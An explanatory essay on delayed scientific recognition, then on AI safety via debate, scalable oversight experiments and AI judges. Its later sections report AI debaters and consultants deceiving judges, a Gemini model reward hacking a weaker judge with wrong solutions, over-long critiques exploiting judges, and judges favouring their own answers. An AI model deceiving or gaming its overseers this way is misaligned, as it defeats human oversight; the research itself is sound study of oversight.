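The largest shares of the top 0.1% came from physics, chemistry, and general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, followed by mathematics and general medicine. Ke and colleagues infer that physics, chemistry and mathematics produce sleeping beauties at higher rates than other fields, but a field's share of the total also depends on how many papers it publishes.

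Many revivals happened when researchers in another discipline found a use for the paper. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a conflict in a small social group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using its data to test methods for finding communities in networks.

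Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data has a B of 3,978, the sixth highest in the set, and its citations took off only in 2002. It describes what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a way of summarising many variables with a few. But as Works in Progress points out, researchers from psychology to palaeontology had long used the method, and basic statistics courses taught it. Scientists had been using Pearson's discovery largely without citing his paper. Similarly, citations of the 1922 paper behind Fisher's exact test took off only in 2006, although researchers had routinely used the test for decades.

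The paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen (1935) ranks 14th, with a B of 2,258. It argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality, because two particles that have interacted seem to stay connected at any distance. The paper made a headline in the *New York Times*, and Einstein and Niels Bohr debated it for the rest of their lives. But there was no way to test the argument until John Bell worked out in 1964 how experiments might decide the matter. By the early 1980s, physicists had lasers good enough to do those experiments convincingly.

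The experimental results supported quantum mechanics and went against the hidden variables with which Einstein had hoped to complete it. The 1935 paper turned out to be extremely important even though its main point was probably wrong. Someone judging it that year could have correctly predicted which side the experiments would favour and still have badly underrated the paper.

### A smaller delay that affects more papers

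Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, looked for a milder delay across a much larger group of papers. From 34.4 million papers published between 1900 and 2020, they built networks that link two topics when a paper first covers both. They focused on links that close a ring of topics while leaving its middle empty. Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper on computing with DNA closed such a ring by directly linking DNA computation to a famous mathematical routing problem. Earlier work had connected the two only indirectly, through topics such as image processing.

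Only 0.84% of papers opened a gap of this kind. Compared with papers that linked no new topics, they received 6.1% fewer citations in their first five years but 31.4% more over twenty, catching up after about eight years. Papers that linked two topics for the first time without opening a gap showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with 1.9% fewer citations in the first five years and 6.0% more over twenty.

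An early shortfall of 6.1% is small and doesn't amount to neglect, and Adleman's paper had 253 citations within five years. But the shortfall suggests that an evaluator who counts citations after five years will slightly underrate this kind of work, and that waiting longer would help, as it helped the experts in Alice Huang's simulation. The finding about delay comes from a single database, although Kedrick and colleagues repeated their main results on total impact in five others. The topic labels are another weakness, because the database's compilers assigned standard labels to old papers. An idea that never caught on may have no label, in which case the study could not identify the paper that introduced it as opening a topic.

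*Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) found that delayed recognition is very rare under a strict definition. It examined more than 940 million pairs of papers that other authors had cited together and identified 1,196 cases, or about one in 800,000.

### Four explanations

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber attributed late recognition to resistance from scientists. As Mir and Ausloos summarise him, scientists resist a new idea because it goes against the prevailing science, because they specialise in something else, or because its author has low standing. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in 1972 that some discoveries are premature, meaning that nobody can yet connect them by logical steps to what scientists already accept. His example was the discovery that genes are made of DNA. Other discoveries are recognised only when an instrument can test them or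 someone finds a use for them, and some are missed because they appear where the relevant researchers don't look.

The physics cases mostly suggest that recognition came late because instruments and materials were missing. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes five papers from the 1950s and 1960 on how electrons hop between ions in certain magnetic crystals. Interest in all five revived in 1994, after a team at Siemens found that the electrical resistance of such a crystal changed greatly in a magnetic field. Neither hostility to an author nor obscurity would explain this shared revival, since the papers came from several groups and had appeared in a leading physics journal. Philip Wallace's 1947 calculation of how electrons behave in a single layer of graphite was similarly recognised only after 56 years, when Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov made such layers and started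 the boom in graphene.

Low standing can't explain the neglect of a paper by Einstein, and obscurity doesn't explain the many sleeping beauties in *Nature* and *Science*. Obscurity may have played some part in the neglect of Romans's paper, which described a model in supergravity, a theory that few physicists were pursuing at the time. Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995 without knowing of the paper. A colleague then remembered it, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

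Osamu Shimomura found green fluorescent protein in a jellyfish and first reported it in 1962, but he later admitted that he hadn't known what to do with it. Thirty years later, biologists cloned its gene, and Martin Chalfie used the gene to make cells in living worms glow, which let researchers see where a gene was active. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports van Raan's finding that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics, papers that go unnoticed for years, revived when patents mentioned them.

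Peyton Rous's 1911 experiment comes closest to Stent's idea. Rous filtered the cells and bacteria out of a chicken tumour and injected what was left into a healthy chicken, which developed cancer. The cause was a virus, but he couldn't isolate it, and the idea of an infectious cancer had little connection to existing knowledge. Other scientists appreciated the result only after 1951, when researchers isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice.

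### Mendel, stomach ulcers and messenger RNA

Mendel presented his experiments with peas in Brünn, now Brno, in 1865. When he crossed plants with round and wrinkled seeds, all the offspring had round seeds, but in the next generation about a quarter of the seeds were wrinkled again. He explained this by supposing that each plant inherits one factor from each parent. The local natural history society published his paper, whose title mentioned only experiments on plant hybrids.

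Mendel's work was overlooked partly because it was obscure, but he also wrote at length to Carl Nägeli, one of Europe's leading botanists, who saw the ratios and was not impressed. Nägeli encouraged him to work on hawkweeds, which often make seeds without fertilisation, so the ratios did not appear. At the time, nobody knew of anything in a cell that behaved like Mendel's factors.

In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same ratios in their own plants, and other biologists soon confirmed them. By then biologists had also watched chromosomes divide, and within a few years some proposed that chromosomes carried the factors. This fits Stent's account well. It is less certain how completely Mendel's work was neglected. Mir and Ausloos say that Garfield disputed the neglect in 1970, although he and Glänzel still called Mendel a classic example of late recognition in 2004.

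Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began noticing curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, grew the bacteria and found them in nearly all their patients with duodenal ulcers. Most specialists thought ulcers came from too much acid, and many thought bacteria could not live in the stomach. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down Marshall's proposal to present the work at its meeting.

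The sceptics reasonably objected that the bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged, and that many people who carried them had no ulcer. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and his stomach became inflamed, which was evidence that they caused inflammation but not that they caused ulcers. In later trials, ulcers came back far less often in treated patients whose infection had cleared than in those whose infection remained. In 1994, an expert panel at the NIH recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who were infected.

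The kind of resistance Barber described probably slowed acceptance of Marshall and Warren's discovery, but they were hardly ignored. *The Lancet* published their main paper in 1984, and other laboratories soon found the bacteria too. The paper did not contain the evidence that should persuade a fair-minded doctor, and researchers spent much of the following decade producing it.

Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to make medicines from messenger RNA, which carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. Funders repeatedly turned her down. They knew that messenger RNA breaks down quickly, and laboratory-made versions caused inflammation. Like the reviewers who rejected Mario Capecchi's proposal to alter chosen genes, they were judging an untested idea with serious known problems.

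In 2005 Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that replacing one of the RNA's building blocks with a slightly altered version largely prevented the immune reaction. This was much better evidence than the earlier funders had, but it came from cells in a dish, and a medicine would still need a way to get the RNA into a patient's cells. BioNTech and Moderna were working with modified RNA well before the pandemic. Most other people changed their minds in 2020, when large trials showed that vaccines made this way prevented COVID-19.

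### The discoveries that nobody went back to

Scientists eventually recognised all of these discoveries, as well as the rejected papers that later won Nobel Prizes, which is why their stories are known. In citation data, a discovery that is still overlooked looks the same as a paper that deserves to be ignored.

Ke and colleagues left out 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in their database because nobody had cited them. Their results would be the same however many of those papers reported something important. If one in 10,000 did, that would be about 1,280 papers, more than the 1,000 top sleeping beauties they examined.

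Most neglected papers surely deserve no revival. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". What he calls the Mendel syndrome is therefore a weak defence for a scientist with few citations. If half of the 450,000 papers Glänzel and Garfield studied had few citations at first, only about one in 3,750 of those became highly cited within 20 years.

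Some lost results may not matter much because somebody else finds them. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in which several people made the same discovery independently, and Dean Simonton later collected 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched citation data for more cases, looking for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier work, such as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's papers building on Kurt Gödel. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But a list of repeated discoveries can't show how many discoveries were made only once, and Li and colleagues began with papers that had at least 100 citations. Even when a result is rediscovered, as Mendel's was, science may have lost decades.

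A search of old literature could give a better estimate. Researchers could take a random sample of results that scientists now consider important and look for earlier, unnoticed papers that reported the same things. They would need to search by content, because unnoticed papers have few citations to follow. This would show how often important results had been found before and overlooked, but it would miss results that nobody has found again.

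Those can be estimated indirectly, because a forgotten result can return in two ways: someone finds the old paper, or someone makes the discovery afresh. Suppose a search turned up 60 results that returned the first way and 40 that returned the second, with 20 on both lists. If the two were independent, the total number of important forgotten results would be about

60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120.

Of these, 80 have returned and 40 are still missing. In practice the two are linked, because a rediscovery often leads people to the old paper, as Polchinski's rediscovery led them to Romans's paper. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimate of what is missing is too low.

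The direct method is to read neglected papers and try to repeat the most promising results. If one in 10,000 were important, specialists would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of reading an important one. Software could do much of the first reading. Works in Progress reported in 2023 that text analysis might pick out links between genes and diseases years before researchers noticed them, but such tools also suggested many useless combinations. Neither software nor specialists would help much with a result that is still premature, because they would have no more to connect it to than Nägeli did when he read about Mendel's peas.

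## Whether debate lets a weaker judge choose correctly

A judge who can't follow an expert's whole argument may still be able to check one small step of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using this to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two equally strong systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to win.

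In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge only has to settle the point about passports, not compare Alaska and Bali in full. If Alice switches to Hawaii instead of answering, she also loses, because switching concedes the argument.

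A novice can also learn from which expert answers the other's objections, which Goldman calls dialectical superiority, but the novice may understand none of the answers. In the debates Irving and colleagues propose, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach something the judge can check. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested by experiment.

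### What the mathematics proves

Irving and colleagues also give an example in which the debaters count prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes up to 1,024. There are 172, but Alice says there are 173.

She now has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks it, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and Alice has to claim, for example, that 1,023 is prime. The judge divides it by 3 and Alice loses. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no wrong number to pick.

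Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory it takes to solve them. The theorem in *AI safety via debate* concerns a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning his work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can handle the problems in a class called NP if one system gives him an answer to check, and every problem in a class called PSPACE if two systems debate in front of him for a polynomial number of rounds. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

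The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In the example about counting primes, Bob has to know how many primes are in each half. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would take only about 332 splits, but no known method could do the counting in practice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar who can use exponentially more, but the method covers fewer problems.

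The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce debaters who play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against concluding from the result that people could supervise any AI that solves PSPACE problems, and argues that research should focus on what the systems can learn. Irving and colleagues themselves call the result an analogy.

Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier, which identified the digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then took turns revealing six pixels in total. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the dishonest debater was credited with a win if any of the nine wrong digits would have beaten the right one. But the debaters could not lie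 about a pixel, so all the evidence the judge saw was true.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Later experiments used stories instead of pictures. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories the judges were not allowed to read. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations that the software had verified. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team.

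The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with language models as debaters and both models and people as judges.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
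|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate didn't help with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. This suggests that judges relying on a consultant become less accurate as the consultant gets better at deceiving them. Khan and colleagues also found this when they selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness. In debates, selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, because it helped the honest side more.

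But consultancy is an easy method to beat. The consultants in these experiments argued for the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who believed every one of them would score 50%. An adviser who was free to choose his answer might be right 90% of the time, and a judge who always believed him would score 90%.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions, which included mathematics, coding and logic. The judge also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped only slightly or not at all.

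Much of the early success therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence he didn't have. That is useful, and it is much of what lawyers do for a jury. But a patient who has seen her own scan and can't interpret it needs help with reasoning, and there was little evidence in these experiments that debate provides it.

Kenton and colleagues also let a consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In a debate where one side chose its answer, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

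### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate where the judge can see everything, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each of the five pairs of models, the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge.

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, answered the problem and defended its answer. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the proposer's answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The proposer still defended its own answer and never had to argue for one it thought was wrong.

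Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. Suppose 74 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who approves everything is right 74% of the time. Another judge who accepts 54 of the 74 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 26 wrong ones is also right 74% of the time, but his verdicts contain some information. Elasky and colleagues instead calculated an F1 score for each type of verdict:

2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

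For the verdict "wrong", a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer he rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer he accepts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for "correct" and "wrong". The judge who approves everything gets 43% because his score for "wrong" is zero. The other judge gets 71%.

| Task | Debater (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
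|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge got a simpler prompt. In all three pairs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many correct ones as before. If developers use the verdicts to train a model, accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work.

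Elasky and colleagues think debate failed in the other two pairs because the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and because the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic to read. The gpt-oss judge had checked the answer in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in the consultancies, but in only 16–31% in the debates, where it mostly summarised the critic's arguments.

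This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. An irrelevant measure would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two, and Elasky and colleagues compared at least three measures. Both problems also occurred in the same two pairs, so this experiment can't show whether either problem alone would have prevented a gain.

The gains also didn't depend on the debaters answering each other. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges did just as well and gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the three successful pairs. Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on the exchange of objections to narrow the disagreement to something the judge can check. So this experiment is better evidence for a second opinion from a good critic than for debate.

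### A flaw that neither debater can find

An honest debater may be unable to refute a false argument. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and even she doesn't know which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. If he has to attack a single step, he has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the flawed one. The judge can't rule for him just because he insists there is a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

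The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover-estimator debate in response in 2025. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to dispute one of his estimates. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she will struggle to find an estimate that is clearly wrong.

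The method works only if small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the method guarantees honesty on average over many questions, but not on any particular one, and that Bob's best strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's. They propose a simpler debate that covers the same problems without the last two limits.

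In the main example, Alice claims that most of the published papers on a question support her. Suppose she says two thirds do, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts on her side don't belong there. If Bob picks one of them at random, he has a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her, or about 94% if he repeats this ten times. If each claim about a paper rests on further claims, and those on others, his chance in a three-level debate falls to 1 in 64, and he would need about 190 tries to reach 95%.

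Alice might instead claim that 50 of 99 papers support her. Bob might then have to check all 50, because a single error would overturn her majority. The rules therefore let him object that her claim is too fragile, in which case she loses.

That seems fair for a claim about what most papers show, but it rules out long chains of reasoning where every step is essential, such as a 100-step mathematical proof or some arguments for new scientific theories. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats the human judge as a black box that only answers questions. So a debate can avoid Barnes's problem when an argument can survive a few mistakes, but for the most fragile arguments somebody still has to check nearly every step.

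### Judges who reward persuasion

Debaters may also learn to persuade the judge instead of informing him. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

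The AIs' advantage seems to have come from giving people more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. Persuading people with information is less sinister than persuading them with charm, but a novice can't check so many facts so quickly and may not notice which ones are missing.

These conversations are closer to consultancy than to debate, because the persuader had no equally skilled opponent to point out what it omitted. They are strong evidence against trusting a novice to question a single AI. Persuasive skill would undermine debate only if it helped the dishonest side at least as much as the honest side, and Khan and colleagues found that it helped the honest side more on questions about stories.

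But rhetoric can still sway the judges of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The two sides never both used tricks in the same debate, so the experiment doesn't show who would gain if they did.

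People who start with false beliefs are another hard case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on unfamiliar developments in science and technology. They chose the judges so that about half began with the wrong general idea. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

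The judges in the debate group started below 50%, so even a debate that merely confused them would have raised their score toward 50%. The percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debate, which is not clearly better than chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate mainly for training, where a system has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as its reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its solutions,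 the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when software checked the answers.

However, the researchers first had to limit the length of the critic's replies. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting replies to at most 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. The researchers think training by debate will probably teach systems to exploit the judge unless the systems are restricted.

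### What would settle it

Nearly all of these experiments used stories, puzzles, code or mathematics, where the researchers knew the right answers. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help with research proposals and experimental designs, but they haven't tested it on either. The gaps in ability were also fairly modest. In most experiments, the debaters either had read something the judge hadn't or were somewhat better models. None of the experiments tested human judges with debaters who reasoned far better than any human expert and had trained for a long time to deceive them.

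A more convincing experiment would use questions that specialists had answered slowly and kept unpublished, so the judges could not work out the answers or look them up. Researchers would train the debaters to win, and would include some long arguments with hard-to-find flaws. They would then compare full debate with a single critique, with a consultant that chose its own answer, and with judges who had the same time but no help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, they would need about 290 judgments in each group.

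Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with stronger and stronger debaters while keeping the judges the same. If accuracy kept rising, lying would probably be harder than refuting lies, at least on questions like those. If accuracy fell, debate would be least reliable with the strongest debaters, which is when people most need it.

A debate can only bring out evidence that somebody could find. Two perfect debaters arguing in the 1920s about Wegener's claim that continents move would soon have reached the question of what force could move them, which nobody could answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. A judge who concluded that it was still unclear whether continents move would have had a more accurate view of the evidence than most geologists did at the time.

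## Whether an AI system can recognise a better one

Developers who use one AI model to judge another usually ask for a verdict without a debate. They give the judge model a question, one or two answers, and instructions on what to look for. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a score or a choice that a program can read.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two ways for a language model to judge answers. In single-answer grading, the judge scores each answer separately, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Grading requires fewer judgements, since 100 models need only 100 scores per question but form 4,950 pairs. But grading can miss small differences between answers, and its scores are likely to change more than comparisons do if the developer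 changes the judge. In a comparison, the order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

A developer choosing between possible successors needs a judge that can recognise a model better than itself, which is harder than grading weaker models.

### Judging the next half-year's models

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the best models from one half-year can estimate how good the next half-year's models are. A benchmark saturates when the leading models all score close to 100%, so their scores no longer separate them. The study examines whether a judge can still tell these models apart by how they reached their answers.

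The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each group, they took the three strongest models of the previous half-year and split the benchmark questions into an easy set, which all three had answered correctly, and a hard set. One of those three then acted as judge. It was given two correct solutions to an easy question and had to pick the one from the more capable model. The researchers measured each new model's capability on the hard questions, which the judge was never shown.

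To turn these choices into a number, the researchers assume that the log odds of one model beating another are proportional to the difference in their capability:

ln(wins ÷ losses) ≈ k × (capability of the first − capability of the second).

The researchers estimate k, the judge's sensitivity, from comparisons among older models whose capabilities they already know. Suppose the judge prefers a new model to an old one in 75 of 100 comparisons. Adding one to each count, to avoid dividing by zero, gives log odds of ln(76 ÷ 26), or about 1.07. If k is 1.5 and the old model's capability is 0.5, the new model's estimated capability is 0.5 + 1.07 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.2. They average these estimates over many old models and benchmarks.

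They tested this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The table gives the average squared error of the estimates. The baseline assumes no progress and assigns every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models.

| Field | Baseline | Single-answer grading | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
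| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| Average | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

An error of 0.26 means the estimates were typically off by about half a unit. For comparison, gpt-oss-20b, a weak older model, and GLM-5.2, a strong newer one, were 1.7 units apart in science. Pairwise comparison was clearly the best method overall, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

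One example suggests why comparing worked better than grading. Both of those models correctly solved a standard problem in quantum mechanics. When the judge graded the solutions separately, it gave each a 6 out of 10, mostly because of the level of physics the question required, which was the same for both. When it saw the solutions side by side, it chose GLM-5.2's regardless of order, because that model had derived the result while the other had recalled it.

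But GLM-5.2's derivation contained a small error, and none of the four verdicts mentioned it. The judge relied on the presence of a derivation, much as a layperson can recognise the right sort of reply without knowing whether it is true. This worked because better models tend to write more thorough solutions, but it might stop working if developers trained models to win such comparisons.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores that new models are usually better than old ones. Someone who knew only each new group's average and assigned it to every model in the group would have had an error of about 0.18 on the study's overall capability scale, though this comparison is rough because that scale includes the easy questions. Nobody knows the new average in advance, so the judges' ability to notice the progress is useful. But much of their success may have come from seeing that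 the new models were better as a group, which doesn't tell a developer which one to choose. The best evidence that the judges could also rank the new models comes from coding in late 2025, where the models differed most from one another and the error was only 0.17.

The judges did very badly on reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. Several developers released such models in early 2025, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2 to 3 units. The squared error for these five was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, but it was still large. Older models had given the judges a reasonable guide to what a good solution looked like, but the new models' solutions did not fit it.

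### Checking a better model's answer

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, asked models to judge whether an answer was right, which is harder than comparing correct solutions. One model answered a question, and a second read the answer and either kept it or corrected it. They tested 48 pairs of models, with each model taking both roles, on more than 6,700 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning.

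Review often looks effective because it is usually compared with the model that answered first. When Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 percentage points. But accuracy would have been another 6.4 points higher if Qwen3-8B had answered the questions itself. Zhang and Shrestha therefore compared each result with the stronger model working alone, and review beat it in only 9 of the 96 directions.

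When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average. On questions that only the stronger model could solve alone, the final answer was wrong 15% of the time after the weaker model's review. On questions that only the weaker model could solve alone, the final answer was right 17% of the time. The weaker model therefore corrected wrong answers at only a slightly higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and accuracy fell because there were more right answers to spoil.

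The reviewers' main problem was following the answer they had just read. One question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, and Qwen3-8B correctly counted 11 when it worked alone. Llama-3.1-8B stopped at 29 and answered 10. When Qwen3-8B reviewed that answer, it worked out the correct limit but copied the shorter list of primes and also answered 10, so its review did not provide a useful independent check.

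Letting both models answer separately and then choosing between the answers worked better. A small program that chose based on the models' confidence and the length of their answers was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. A commercial judge model that read both answers gained 4.1 points, out of about 7.6 possible with a perfect judge. But the small program had been trained on questions with known answers. A simpler rule that didn't need known answers and always chose the more confident model's answer was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model alone.

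All the reviewer models had at most 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 probably have. Better models may be harder to sway, though a short test with one model's reasoning mode switched on found the same shortfall.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested more directly whether models can judge work they couldn't do themselves. They had a model damage good answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. A small model then tried to repair each answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. The researchers kept the cases in which only the repair made with the complaint fixed the fault, so they knew which repair was better.

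A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged these pairs. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it had repaired the same fault without a complaint, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed one. Its error rate therefore more than doubled on faults it had missed itself. Even then, it did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, which contradicts a strict version of Socrates's claim that only a doctor can pick out a doctor.

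These figures come from a single judge model and artificial faults. Some faults may have been hard for any judge to notice, even one that could repair them. The task gets harder when a better model writes the answers. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the two versions, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. It could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the faulty version in the other cases.

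### Favouring its own answers

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It could make a developer's current model reject a better successor that writes or reasons differently.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, with a short explanation for each answer. Each model then compared its own answers with those of the others, without labels showing which model had written them. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer 73% of the time, although its answer was right 66% of the time. The weaker models underrated their own answers.

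An AI judge may prefer its own wrong answer to a rival's correct one because it repeats its mistake when judging, rather than because it favours its own style. To separate these causes, Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then chose the rival's correct answer more often. The same change had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters found the original and altered versions equally good. Some of the preference must therefore have come from the judge recognising its own style.

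The researchers expected to reduce self-preference further by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. Instead, self-preference increased. With no difference in style, the judge relied more on whether it agreed with the answer.

Hiding authorship can therefore stop a judge from favouring its own style, but not its own opinions. Blind peer review has the same limit, since a referee who doesn't know the author can still prefer conclusions she already believes. Mahbub and Feng point out that removing this preference completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct.

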